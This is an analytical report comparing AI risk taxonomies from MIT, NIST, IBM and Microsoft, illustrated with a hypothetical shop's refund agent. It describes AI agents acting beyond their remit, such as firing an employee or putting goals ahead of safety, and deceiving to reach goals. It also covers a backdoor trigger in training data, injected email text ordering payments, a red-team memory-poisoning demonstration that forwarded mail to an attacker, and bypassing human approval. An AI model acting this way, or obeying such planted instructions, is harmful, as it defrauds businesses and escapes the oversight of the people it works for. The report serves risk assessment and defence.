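The team added a seventh domain for the first kind, combined security with privacy, and placed competition and governance under socioeconomic harms. By the team's final count, the 2022 paper covers 13 of the 24 subdomains. Six of the 11 missing subdomains are in the new seventh domain. Another is the loss of human agency, which includes people handing over important decisions to AI. These gaps closely match those found by comparing the early lists with Chan and colleagues' paper on agentic systems. The match strengthens the case that the starting list was weakest on systems that act on their own, although its authors had deliberately left some of this out.

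### From 23 subdomains to 24

The first version of the repository, in August 2024, held about 770 risks drawn from 43 documents and grouped into 23 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version in December 2025. The paper describing that version, published in March 2026, reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents, grouped into 24 subdomains.

The extra subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other. For example, two agents might fail to coordinate, or might collude against the people they work for. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the addition reflected recent research on complex interactions between agents.

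None of the first 56 documents in the database had an entry that the team classified as a multi-agent risk. In April 2025 the team added nine documents, three of which had such entries. One of the three, a report by Hammond and colleagues, covered only multi-agent risks. By the end of 2025, five documents had such entries, or 7% of the documents with classified risks.

The review team excluded documents about a single category of risk. A strict reading of that rule could have excluded the report by Hammond and colleagues, which is about multi-agent risk. But multi-agent risk was not yet a category in the taxonomy when the report came out, and the report showed that the taxonomy was incomplete without it.

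### What each method tends to miss

IBM relied on its own experts, NIST combined staff work with public consultation, and the MIT team reviewed published documents. The MIT repository includes NIST's list and, through the Risk Atlas, IBM's, so it offers a rough way to compare them.

The MIT team found 16 of its 24 subdomains in the Risk Atlas. The missing ones include concentration of power, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems pursuing their own goals. These omissions make sense in a list for customers, since a shop that buys a chatbot can do little about competition between AI companies. But an internal board will tend to overlook harms that do not affect the company or its customers. Such a board can also work quickly and label every entry, which neither of the other groups did.

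Consultation can reach people whom a company would not ask, but an agency still sets the questions, and the people with time to reply may not be those most at risk. Disputed or poorly documented risks are easily dropped during the process, as the loss of misalignment from NIST's draft suggests. Anyone can see that loss by comparing the April and July versions. Outsiders can't check a company board's changes in the same way unless it publishes its drafts.

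The team counted 10 subdomains in NIST's list, but that number is misleading because the team placed each risk only in the subdomain that suited it best. A list of 12 broad entries can therefore cover at most 12 subdomains. This method makes short lists with broad entries look less complete than long, detailed ones, even if they cover the same risks. For example, NIST's entry on harmful bias explicitly includes worse performance for some groups, but the database shows that subdomain as missing from NIST's list.

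A systematic review is the easiest of the three to check, but it can only collect what has already been written down in the right form. The 74 documents do not include Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper on agentic systems, perhaps because it focused more on defining agency than on classifying risks. The starting taxonomy also affects the result. The MIT team calls it a "lens" and tried to limit its influence by classifying risks as originally worded. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories.

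Combining the methods helps only partly. The MIT team asked experts for missing documents and found several, but it could still add only risks that appeared in a document. If an engineer at a bank noticed a new kind of agent failure and told only her manager, the failure would not reach any of the three lists.

### Does frequency show importance?

Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the repository's documents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 60%. Multi-agent risks appear in only 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. If many groups name the same risk, that is some evidence that it is plausible and that people in the field recognise it, but the counts should not be treated as votes.

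The evidence would be stronger if the groups had worked independently. The 2021 and 2022 papers by Weidinger and colleagues count as two documents, although the second is a revision of the first. The database also includes successive versions of the *International AI Safety Report*. By November 2025 other works had cited the 2021 paper more than 1,100 times, so many later authors probably knew it well. If 30 lists contain a risk and 20 of them copied it from the other ten, there are at most ten independent judgements.

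How prominent a topic looks also depends on whether one counts risks or documents. Multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each make up about 3% of the risks in the database. But 37% of documents mention false or misleading information, more than five times the share that mention multi-agent risks. A few specialised reports with many detailed entries can make a topic look as prominent as one that dozens of authors mention briefly.

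A low count can reflect either a proven harm that authors file under another heading or a speculative one that few have considered. Only 16% of documents have an entry that the team placed under unequal performance across groups, although the Gender Shades study had measured a large gap of this kind in 2018. The welfare of AI systems is also rare in the lists, but whether any AI system can be harmed remains an open question.

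Most importantly, the database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and a risk that appears in 50 lists might do far less harm than one that appears in two. Many of the documents could not have supplied that information in a comparable form. Only 12 define risk explicitly, their definitions differ, and 32 do not describe their methods in any detail.

The repository's creators do not treat it as a ranking either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project it belongs to, has a separate survey of experts for people who ask which risks matter most, and a tracker of reported incidents for questions about harms that have already happened. Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, described it as a comprehensive checklist in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. He said the team planned to use it to find shortcomings in how organisations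 respond to AI risks, such as everyone concentrating on one type of risk and overlooking others of similar importance.

A low count is especially weak evidence of safety for agents. The MIT team notes that most of the lists concentrate on language models and pay less attention to agents and multi-agent systems. Lists written with chatbots in mind will rarely include risks that arise only when a model can act.

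## IBM's tables of amplified and new agent risks, March 2025

IBM's AI Ethics Board published a separate list of agent risks, *AI agents*, in March 2025. It builds on IBM's 2024 table of foundation-model risks and has 22 entries, each labeled either as new in agents or as amplifying a risk in the earlier table. The list leaves out risks that stay the same, so readers have to compare the two documents to find them.

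The board calls the paper version one and expects to expand it. IBM sells agents, and the paper begins with their benefits, some of which it quantifies. For example, AskHR, an agent for IBM's own staff, handles 94% of employee queries and resolves about 10.1 million interactions a year. The paper has no such figures for the risks, and its examples of them are hypothetical, whereas the 2024 paper illustrated many entries with press reports. The 2025 paper's labels therefore rest on the board's reasoning about what agents can do.

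### Four characteristics of agents

IBM starts from three things an agent can do without continuous human oversight: affect the physical or digital world, consult resources and use tools, and choose which resources, tools or other agents to use.

The board derives four characteristics from these abilities:

- opaqueness, because people have a limited view of how an agent works and interacts with other systems
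- open-endedness, because the agent can choose its own resources, tools and partner agents, which makes unexpected actions more likely
- complexity, which results from open-endedness and grows with it
- non-reversibility, because some actions in the world cannot be undone

Complexity can grow quickly as an agent gains tools. If the refund agent settles a claim with five tool calls, having three tools allows 243 different sequences (3^5), while having ten allows 100,000 (10^5). A shop that had tested every sequence for the three-tool agent would have covered about 0.24% of those for the ten-tool agent.

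The board's open-endedness resembles what Chan and colleagues called underspecification in 2023, and non-reversibility can result from what they called directness of impact. But their other two characteristics, goal-directedness and long-term planning, have no equivalent among IBM's four.

### The 22 entries

The paper has separate tables for risks, challenges and societal impacts. It gives a reason for every label except those on societal impacts.

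| Entry | What could happen | Label | IBM's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | | | |
| Misaligned actions | The agent acts against human values, guidelines or policies | Amplified | It can act autonomously |
| Discriminatory actions | Its decisions unfairly favour one group | Amplified | It acts autonomously and affects the world; it may consult biased resources or select resources in a biased way |
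| Data bias | It changes a database in a way that biases later decisions | New | It affects the world; open-endedness |
| Over- or under-reliance | People trust the agent too much or too little | Amplified | Its actions make trust harder to judge |
| Redundant actions | It takes needless actions or repeats them without progress | New | It can act |
| Attack on external resources | Attackers tamper with tools, databases or other agents that it relies on | New | It can act and has access to more resources; open-endedness and complexity |
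| Unauthorized use | Attackers gain access to the agent or its components | Amplified | It can act, is more capable and is personalised |
| Exploit trust mismatch | Injection attacks cross a boundary between trusted and less trusted parts of a system | Amplified | Open-endedness; complexity |
| Function-calling hallucination | It calls the wrong tool or fills in the wrong details | New | It uses tools and can act |
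| Sharing information with users | It gives users personal, confidential or proprietary information | Amplified | It has many components and can act |
| Sharing information with tools | It gives such information to tools or other agents | New | It has many components and can act |
| Unexplainable and untraceable actions | Nobody can establish why it acted or what it relied on | Amplified | Cause and effect are hard to trace across components |
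| Lack of transparency | Its design, testing or interactions lack documentation | Amplified | It depends on the documentation of other tools and agents |
| **Challenges** | | | |
| Evaluation | Its performance is hard to measure | Amplified | Complexity |
| Mitigation and maintenance | Faults are hard to locate and fix | Amplified | Complexity; open-endedness |
| Reproducibility | A result is hard to repeat because tools change or disappear | New | Open-endedness |
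| Accountability | Responsibility for an action is hard to assign | Amplified | Complexity; open-endedness; components from different vendors |
| Compliance | There may be too little information to tell whether the whole system is legal | Amplified | Open-endedness; complexity; lack of transparency |
| **Societal impacts** | | | |
| Human dignity | Workers feel devalued because agents seem better at their jobs | Amplified | None given |
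| Human agency | People think critically, choose and act independently less often | Amplified | None given |
| Jobs | Agents automate roles and displace workers | Amplified | None given |
| Environment | Complex tasks and redundant actions use more computing power | Amplified | None given |

The tables list six new entries and 16 amplified ones. Five of the 13 risks are new, as is one of the five challenges. The rest, including all four societal impacts, are amplified.

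The board's reasons do not always explain why a risk is labeled "amplified" or "new". The board labels the risk of sharing information with users as amplified and the risk of sharing it with tools as new, but gives the same reason for both. The labels probably differ because the 2024 table already covered models that reveal personal information in their output but had no entry for passing it to a tool.

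The amplified entries on human dignity, the difficulty of evaluating a system and the difficulty of maintaining one have no obvious counterpart in the 2024 table. By the board's stated rule, these three should be listed as new. The board may have called them amplified because it considered the problems already known, even if the earlier table had left them out.

The entry on misaligned actions has a similar difficulty. It covers agents that apply learned goals inappropriately in unfamiliar situations and agents that use deception to reach a goal, neither of which had an entry in the 2024 table. Including them is still an advance, since NIST had dropped misalignment and deceptive behaviour from its own list the year before.

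In 2024, IBM used the heading "human agency" for misinformation and manipulation, while its March 2025 agent entry of the same name covers people handing over their thinking and decisions to a machine. Both can reduce a person's control over their own life, but evidence that agents amplify one would not show that they amplify the other.

The board names non-reversibility as one of the four characteristics, but it appears in none of the 18 stated reasons. The omission is surprising because an action's severity depends heavily on whether it can be undone. For example, a wrong order number in a note and one in a payment instruction are both function-calling hallucinations labelled "new", although only the note is easy to correct.

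### The entries IBM left out

Fourteen of the 49 entries in the 2024 table have a reasonably clear successor among the amplified agent entries. For example, decision bias became discriminatory actions, and prompt-based attacks became part of exploiting a trust mismatch. The other 35 have no such successor, though both counts depend on how strictly one matches the entries.

| Part of the 2024 table | Entries with no amplified successor |
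|---|---|
| Training data (14) | Data bias; data poisoning; data curation; retraining on a model's own output; limits on data transfer, use and acquisition; data usage rights; data transparency; data provenance; personal information in data; reidentification; data privacy rights; informed consent |
| Prompts and attacks during use (4) | Personal information in prompts; intellectual property in prompts; confidential data in prompts; evasion attacks |
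| Output (11) | Output bias; copyright infringement; hallucination; toxic output; dangerous advice; harmful code generation; disinformation; deliberate generation of toxic content; imitating people without consent; use intended to harm people; failure to disclose that AI made something |
| Legal and societal challenges (6) | Ownership of generated content; intellectual property rights in generated content; exploitation of workers who prepare training data; loss of cultural diversity; students bypassing learning; plagiarism |

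Two of these entries are related to new agent risks. "Data bias" meant biased training data in 2024, but in the agent table it means bias that the agent adds to a database. Hallucination is covered only in the narrower form of mistaken tool calls.

The subtraction removes none of the 14 training-data entries. That seems sensible, since a scaffold does not change the data a developer has already used. The entry on data usage rights, for example, covers copyright in training data. If a developer trained the model on books without permission, the books' authors suffer the same loss whether the model is used in a drafting assistant or a refund agent. An agent might also copy protected material from a website while it works, but that would be a separate infringement.

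Data poisoning is an amplified risk for the refund agent, even though the board did not list it. Suppose an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in the training data that makes the model approve any claim containing a certain phrase. The trigger is equally likely to be present in both systems, but its effect is more severe in the agent. The drafting assistant would produce a bad draft, which a member of staff may reject, while the refund agent could issue a payment.

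Harmful code generation is an even clearer omission. IBM defined it in 2024 as generating code that causes harm when executed. A chatbot's user has to copy and run the code, but a coding agent can often write and run it in the same task. The entry on function-calling hallucination covers mistakes in calling a tool, but a correct call can still run dangerous code.

The risk of hallucination, familiar from ordinary text generation, could be greater or smaller in an agent. A refund agent that looks up the shop's policy may invent fewer rules, but it may pay out money under those it does invent.

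Only copyright is clearly unchanged among these four examples, and the paper gives no sign that the board went through the 49 older entries one by one. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all 35 remaining entries as risks that the board examined and found unchanged, although its rule of including only new and amplified risks in the tables does suggest that reading.

Other IBM publications also count against it. In IBM's *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI*, Manish Bhide, who was among the co-chairs and executive sponsors of the March paper, and two colleagues write that adding agents means "the risks are further amplified". They don't limit this to particular entries, but the statement is too loose to settle the status of any one risk. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* more specifically quotes research that found agents "less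 robust, prone to more harmful behaviors" than language models. If so, the risks of toxic output and dangerous advice may also change with agents.

IBM also revised the list in *AI for business*, an e-book that cites sources from June 2025. The revised list has 23 entries and no societal impacts. Four of the added risks are classed as new: unsupervised autonomy, traceability, a larger attack surface, and harmful and irreversible consequences. Two more, infinite feedback loops and "shared model pitfalls", are classed as amplified. The entry on irreversible consequences fills the gap in the March table, and the one on shared models resembles the 2021 warning that systems built on one model inherit its defects. These additions suggest that when the March table omitted a risk, the board often had not yet considered it or had not given it a separate heading.

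The e-book creates some new inconsistencies. It merges the two entries on sharing information and lists the result as new, so sharing with users is no longer listed as amplified. It also lists infinite loops as amplified and redundant actions as new, although in March an agent stuck in a cycle was the extreme case of redundant actions.

### Sorting the refund agent's risks

The shop is choosing between the refund agent and the drafting assistant, whose drafts a staff member checks before paying any refund. The board's labels use the foundation model as the baseline and don't account for the staff member. The following table shows one reasonable way to sort the risks when that person is included. It covers IBM's 13 risks and two entries from 2024 that the agent tables omit.

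| What goes wrong | IBM's entry and label | Compared with the assistant and a member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays invalid claims because the shop scores it on complaints closed | Misaligned actions: amplified | Amplified, because nobody approves the payments |
| It refuses more valid claims from customers who write poor English | Discriminatory actions: amplified | Unclear; staff may have corrected this bias or shared it |
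| It wrongly marks a customer as a suspected fraudster, and later decisions rely on the mark | Data bias: new | Unclear; staff could make the same entry |
| The manager trusts the agent and stops reading its payment log | Over-reliance: amplified | Amplified, because the log was the last human check |
| It pays one claim twice | Redundant actions: new | Unclear; staff also make duplicate payments |
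| Attackers alter a courier's website so that a delivered parcel appears lost | Attack on external resources: new | Unclear; the website could also fool staff |
| A thief obtains the agent's login and issues refunds | Unauthorized use: amplified | Unclear; a thief could steal a staff login |
| Hidden text in a customer's email instructs the model to pay | Exploit trust mismatch: amplified | Amplified, because the text could previously affect only a draft |
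| It enters the order number as the amount | Function-calling hallucination: new | Unclear; staff also mistype amounts |
| It emails one customer's address to another | Sharing information with users: amplified | Amplified, because nobody reads the email first |
| It sends a customer's medical details to a courier's claims tool | Sharing information with tools: new | Unclear; staff might forward them too |
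| The shop cannot establish why it refused a claim | Unexplainable and untraceable actions: amplified | Unclear; a good log may be better than a clerk's memory |
| The shop cannot find out how an outside supplier's fraud-checking agent works | Lack of transparency: amplified | Amplified, because the assistant needed no such supplier |
| It invents a refund rule and pays under it | Hallucination: not listed | Amplified, because nobody checks the rule first |
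| The developer trained the model on books without permission | Data usage rights: not listed | Unchanged |

None of IBM's five new risks is clearly new compared with this baseline. A malformed tool call is a new cause of wrong payments, but the shop was already losing money to mistyped ones. The board's labels still help engineers, who need to know that tool calls require their own tests. The shop's owner probably cares more about whether wrong payments will become more common or more expensive.

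The owner could answer that by measuring both systems. Suppose staff enter the wrong amount in four payments out of 1,000 but catch three of the mistakes before sending the money. The agent makes only two such mistakes per 1,000, but nobody catches either, so twice as many wrong payments go out. Comparing only the error rates would give the owner the wrong answer because it leaves out the corrections.

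The challenges are practical problems for the shop. It can test the assistant by reading a sample of drafts, but to test the agent it needs a safe copy of the order database and the payment system. If the courier later changes its tracking service, the same claim may produce a different result, which is a reproducibility problem. After a wrong payment, the shop, the model's developer and the payment provider may blame one another. The shop can see societal impacts on its own clerk, who may lose work or feel devalued, but not the effect of agents on employment as a whole.

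IBM also describes safeguards. For example, its consultants look for agents stuck in a loop by tracking the time, the amount of text processed and the number of failed attempts for each task. This could stop an agent that queried the order database for an hour, but it would probably miss a duplicate refund, which takes only two payments. A payment system that rejected a second refund for the same order would be a more direct safeguard.

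Another recommendation is to give an agent only the tools it needs and to run every action with the permissions of the person using it. When a customer uses the refund agent, it should be unable to open other customers' orders. But customers can't issue their own refunds, so the shop would have to give the agent that permission separately. An attacker who hid instructions in an email could try to exploit this extra permission.

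The paper also recommends making people pause before accepting an AI system's advice, so that they rely on it less blindly. That could help the manager who approves each payment in the level 2 version of the refund agent, but it wouldn't help in the level 3 version, where the agent pays without human approval.

The board also recommends filters on the model itself to detect hateful content, attempts to bypass its restrictions, leaks and hallucinations. Several of these concerns appear in the 2024 table but not in the agent tables. The board evidently expects older risks to persist in agents, regardless of what leaving them out of the agent tables implies about their size.

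### How the AI Risk Atlas adopted the labels

IBM's interactive list of risks, the AI Risk Atlas, had no labels for agents at the start of 2025. In February, IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025) used the three labels from the 2024 paper (traditional, amplified and new) and applied the last two to generative AI. By late May, the website also had a group of agentic risks. For example, IBM's *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025) is labelled "Amplified by agentic AI".

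*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), the research paper about the Atlas, shows the same change. In March it described four categories: training data, inference (the use of a trained model), output and non-technical risks. In July Bagehorn and colleagues added a fifth category for agents, which contained 22 of the 95 entries. This category covers the same subjects as the ethics board's tables, but it puts the five challenges under governance, together with lack of transparency.

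The July version labels each entry as a traditional risk of AI, or as amplified by or specific to either generative AI or agentic AI. These labels make the baseline explicit, whereas the word "new" was ambiguous because its baseline had changed between IBM's 2024 and 2025 papers. For example, a reader who sees "specific to generative AI" beside hallucination will not mistake it for a claim about agents.

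However, each entry has only one such label. For hallucination, copyright in training data and harmful code, the label covers the risk's history up to chatbots but not what happens to it in agents. The Atlas therefore contains all the entries needed for a list of risks that are unchanged in agents, but no label identifies them.

Bagehorn and colleagues also kept many older entries beside their agentic versions. For example, over-reliance is listed both as an output risk and as an agent risk. A shop assessing its refund agent can read the older entries in the same place, so it is less likely to forget them. But it could count one problem twice if it added up the relevant entries.

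"Impact on human agency" also appears twice, in almost identical words. Both versions describe autonomous agents taking over people's thinking and decisions, but one is labelled "amplified by generative AI" and the other "amplified by agentic AI". In IBM's 2024 paper, the generative AI entry was about misinformation, so someone may have pasted the agent text over it by mistake.

In March the ethics board listed the bias that an agent adds to a database as a new risk, but in July Bagehorn and colleagues listed it in the Atlas as an amplified one. They kept the board's other five new risks as specific to agentic AI. The paper does not explain the change, but it is defensible because the board had already warned in 2024 that developers might retrain a model on its own undesirable output. Such retraining is another way for an AI system to spoil data that later decisions depend on, though a less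 direct one than an agent editing a database.

The Atlas lists indirect prompt injection as a risk specific to generative AI. It lists exploiting a trust mismatch, which covers injection attacks that lead to unintended tool use, as a risk amplified by agentic AI. This classification fits the view that agents make an existing chatbot problem worse. Shahriar and colleagues instead treat most injection attacks as native to agents. But the Atlas also has an agent-specific entry for attacks on external resources, which includes manipulating an agent into pursuing a different goal. A hacked website with hidden instructions could fit all three entries.

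### Linking the Atlas to other taxonomies

A company that has organised its risk assessments around NIST's list may not want to start again with IBM's. Bagehorn and colleagues therefore built Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that store several taxonomies together and record which of their entries correspond. *GAF-Guard* (2025) notes that it includes material from IBM, NIST and the MIT AI Risk Repository.

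The tools first describe every taxonomy in a common format, called an ontology, which specifies the types of entry, such as risks, models, tests and remedies, and how they can relate to each other. A table then links entries from different taxonomies using a published standard for such links. Finally, a program combines the entries and links into a knowledge graph, a network that software can search. The graph can also link a risk to recommended actions or to a detector that runs alongside an AI system.

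For example, Bagehorn and colleagues show hallucination linked to NIST's entry on confabulation, which means much the same thing, and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The second link is looser, because overreliance is about how people respond to a model's output rather than the output itself. A link can help the shop find related advice, but it does not show that two entries describe the same risk, or that the risk is as large in an agent.

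IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows the tool loading 556 risks in November 2025. Many of these overlap because the collection includes several taxonomies, so there are fewer than 556 distinct risks. The tool can use a language model to identify which risks matter for a planned use, but Bagehorn and colleagues say that compliance work still needs human oversight and manual checks. For the refund agent, a reviewer would need to check the risks the model chose and look for relevant older entries it missed.

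Agent entries are harder to link because few older taxonomies have matching entries. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is designed for audits, has its own agentic category and notes that IBM's Atlas has one too. The frameworks it could map that category to all appeared in 2025 or 2026, and it found few matches elsewhere. So if the shop follows a link from NIST's 2024 list, it may find good advice on invented refund rules but none on paying the same customer twice.

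## Microsoft's list of agent failures and the disagreement over what is new, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, a month after IBM published its tables, Microsoft published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in which Bryan, Severi and colleagues described 27 ways agents can fail and called ten of them novel. The work came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. IBM's board had mostly reasoned from what agents can do, while the Red Team could also draw on its own tests.

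### How the Red Team compiled the list

The team used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a system could fail and trace the consequences. The team looked for failures in five abilities that most agents have at least in part: acting autonomously, observing their surroundings, changing those surroundings, remembering, and working with other agents.

According to Microsoft's announcement, the team catalogued failures from its attacks on the company's own agents, asked other groups inside Microsoft to check and refine the list, and interviewed outside agent developers. Bryan and colleagues add that the team reviewed code and published research, and considered kinds of agent that were still in development.

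The announcement presented the list as grounded in "concrete and realistic failures". A year later, Microsoft called the same list "largely forward-looking". The later description seems more accurate, since nearly all the paper's examples are invented. In one, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee.

The paper does report one real demonstration, on an email assistant with a memory. The team planted an instruction in the memory, and the assistant forwarded messages to an attacker's address. It still handled unrelated emails normally, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

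Engineers who use this kind of analysis often score each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, to decide which to fix first. Bryan and colleagues give no scores. They list effects only for the ten novel failures, and they list the same six effects, from denial of service to loss of users' trust, for all six novel security failures. The paper is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for ranking them.

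### Novel or existing, safety or security

The list classifies failures in two ways: as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing ones. A security failure lets someone read, alter or block something they should not. A safety failure harms users or society through the system's behavior, often with no attacker involved. Novel failures are unique to agents, and nobody has observed them in non-agentic generative AI. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

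| Novel failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| **Security** | |
| Agent compromise | An attacker takes control of an agent |
| Agent injection | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a group |
| Agent impersonation | A malicious agent passes for a trusted one |
| Agent flow manipulation | An attacker changes the order of the work or ends it early |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
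| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Exchanges between agents defeat the restrictions on one of them |
| **Safety** | |
| Intra-agent responsible AI issues | A user sees harmful language in messages between agents |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | The agent favours some users when their needs compete |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Staff no longer know how to do work that they gave to agents |
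| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | The agent puts its goal ahead of people's safety |

For existing failures, the paper also gives a reason why agents make each one worse.

| Existing failure | What goes wrong | Why it is worse in agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | |
| Memory poisoning and theft | An attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory | Most agents rely on memory; autonomy |
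| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | An attacker corrupts a source that the agent consults | More sources; autonomy |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads | Autonomy |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | A harmful action avoids human approval, or a person approves it by mistake | Agents ask for approval less often, so each check matters more |
| Function compromise and malicious functions | An attacker takes over one of the agent's tools | Autonomy |
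| Incorrect permissions | An attacker exploits access that the agent has and its user lacks | Agents need broader access |
| Resource exhaustion | An attacker makes the agent use up computing power | Fewer people are watching |
| Insufficient isolation | The agent reaches systems outside its job | Complex tools; autonomy |
| Excessive agency | The agent does more than anyone expected | Autonomy |
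| Loss of data provenance | The system loses track of where data came from | More data and more components |
| **Safety** | | |
| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Nobody can reconstruct how the agent decided | Agents make more decisions |
| User impersonation | The agent passes for a human | Personalised agents stand in for real people |
| Parasocial relationships | A user becomes harmfully attached to the agent | Personalisation and memory |
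| Bias amplification | The agent absorbs and repeats the biases of a user or another agent | Personalisation, memory and messages between agents |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | A person approves an action without knowing enough about it | Agents do more, and their reasoning is harder to follow |
| Hallucinations | The agent treats false information as fact | Autonomy and users' trust |
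| Misinterpretation of instructions | The agent misunderstands a request and acts on it | Autonomy and users' trust |

"Existing" here means roughly what IBM called "amplified". Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that agents inherit failures from their models, but they include those failures only where the agent adds something to them. So Microsoft's list, like IBM's, has no entries for risks that are the same in an agent as in its model. Governance teams could easily miss this, because the announcement tells them that the guide shows how agents inherit older failures.

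Seven of the ten novel failures need more than one agent. The shop's single refund agent could have only the other three, each of which closely resembles failures in older systems. The paper describes organizational knowledge loss as a form of overreliance, which earlier lists already covered for chatbots. Unfair allocation comes from biases in the underlying model. An agent that puts its goal ahead of people's safety resembles the systems with badly specified goals that Chan and colleagues discussed in 2023. If the shop adds a second agent to check claims for fraud, the seven multi-agent failures also become possible.

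The novel failures are not necessarily the worst ones. Bryan and colleagues list indirect prompt injection among the existing failures, but call it potentially the most significant of all because it affects any system that reads outside material and can lead to other failures.

### Version 2.0

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision.

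People adopted free agent software quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. Within a week, over 1,800 installations were leaking passwords or similar credentials. An audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons.

Another was the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Security researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into commercial use, and the first version had no category for them. Finally, the Red Team had spent 12 months attacking agents already in use.

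The revision added seven categories. Microsoft explains most of them by comparison with something older, but what it compares them with varies.

| Added category | What goes wrong | Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Ordinary supply chain attacks, which deliver harmful code |
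| Goal hijacking | An attacker redirects the agent's goal without fully taking it over | Agent compromise in version 1.0, which did not separate the two clearly |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent gains authority by claiming a role that nobody verifies | The "confused deputy" in ordinary software, a program tricked into misusing its authority |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen misleads an agent that works through it | Version 1.0, which had nothing similar |
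| Session context contamination | Material from early in a long session distorts later decisions | None |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into tool connections | Function compromise in version 1.0, written before such connections were standard |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | A chatbot, where such a leak mostly damages the company's reputation |

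Microsoft explicitly calls only supply chain compromise novel. Capability disclosure looks like an existing failure under the 2025 definitions, because chatbots also reveal their instructions. Goal hijacking and plugin abuse are partly subdivisions of older entries. The list therefore grew because of both new technology and more detailed sorting, and a count of its entries would not separate the two.

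All seven additions concern security. This is expected after a year of simulated attacks, which can show that an agent leaks data but will rarely show that staff have lost their bookkeeping skills. The lack of new safety entries is therefore only weak evidence that the 2025 list covered safety well.

### What a year of attacks changed

Bypassing human approval was the failure the Red Team exploited most consistently. Some people approved harmful actions because they were tired of approval requests. In other cases, no single step seemed to need review, but the combined result did. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious outcome, such as stolen data, without anyone having to click anything after starting the agent.

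Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and attackers often combined them. One successful injection could leave an instruction in memory that affected later sessions. Session contamination was effective and hard to detect because each step looked normal by itself. Many of the most serious attacks depended on details of the system's design, which the agent often revealed when asked.

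Three of these five failures were on the "existing" list of 2025, and the other two were added in 2026. None of the ten "novel" failures appears in Microsoft's summary of its test results, so the risks it had called new were evidently not the ones its testers found easiest to exploit. Those ten could still be harmful, because the systems tested may have contained few groups of agents.

Microsoft reports frequencies only in words such as "very high" and does not say how many systems it attacked or how often it succeeded. It says in its post that the year's findings proved some of its predictions wrong, but does not identify which ones. The team also did not compare the agents with chatbots built on the same models, so the results show which failures testers can exploit in agents but not how much risk an agent adds over a chatbot.

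If a shop has a manager approve every payment its refund agent makes, a manager who sees 200 requests a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. To reduce this risk, Microsoft recommends showing the manager a summary of the actual tool call, such as the amount and the recipient, instead of the agent's own description of it. It also recommends splitting combined actions into parts and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo.

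### Half of published attacks need an agent

Shahriar and colleagues instead reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents and counted the attacks by origin. They found that 50.5% were agent-native, 41.4% were inherited or amplified, and 8.1% were hard to classify. These percentages fit 99 labels, split 50, 41 and 8. There are more labels than papers because one paper can study several kinds of attack.

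The researchers labeled an attack inherited only if it had been demonstrated on a model alone. They labeled it amplified only if a paper reported that the scaffold made the attack more successful, made the model refuse less often or gave attackers more ways in. They labeled it agent-native if it could not happen without memory, tools, a planning loop or a channel between agents.

The results differ between the two most studied kinds of attack. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety restrictions, were inherited or amplified in 20 of 25 labels. This makes sense because anyone can try a jailbreak on a plain chatbot. Most injection labels (23 of 36) were agent-native.

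The 41.4% combines the inherited and amplified classes, so it does not show how many attacks carry over unchanged. The evidence for the amplified class comes largely from experiments that gave the same model harmful requests both in a chat and in an agent.

The rules also require less evidence for the label "agent-native" than for "amplified". A paper that tested only an agent can support the agent-native label if the attack obviously needs memory or tools. The amplified label requires a paper that compares the agent with the model alone or traces the effect to a particular part of the scaffold. A second member of the team checked every label and a third settled disagreements, but Shahriar and colleagues say reasonable people could still draw the line between amplified and agent-native differently.

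The survey's main limitation is that it counts published attacks, which are a poor guide to harm. Researchers choose what to study partly for convenience. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that so many papers study attacks through the user's request or the system's standing instructions because these can be tested without tools or memory. They found no papers on attacks against an agent's reflection on its own work, which may only mean that nobody had tried them.

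The survey's selection rules also affect the count. It excluded papers on language models that did not deal with agents, so many attacks that agents inherit may never have been counted. It also excluded accidents, such as the refund agent paying a customer twice. And the count does not reflect how often criminals use each attack, if they use it at all. Even if half of all published attacks are agent-native, they would not necessarily cause half of the refund agent's losses.

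### Four entries under three sets of labels

IBM, Microsoft and the survey cover some of the same ground, but they often give the same entry different labels.

| Entry | IBM, March 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 | The survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | An example under unauthorized use: amplified | Existing | Agent-native |
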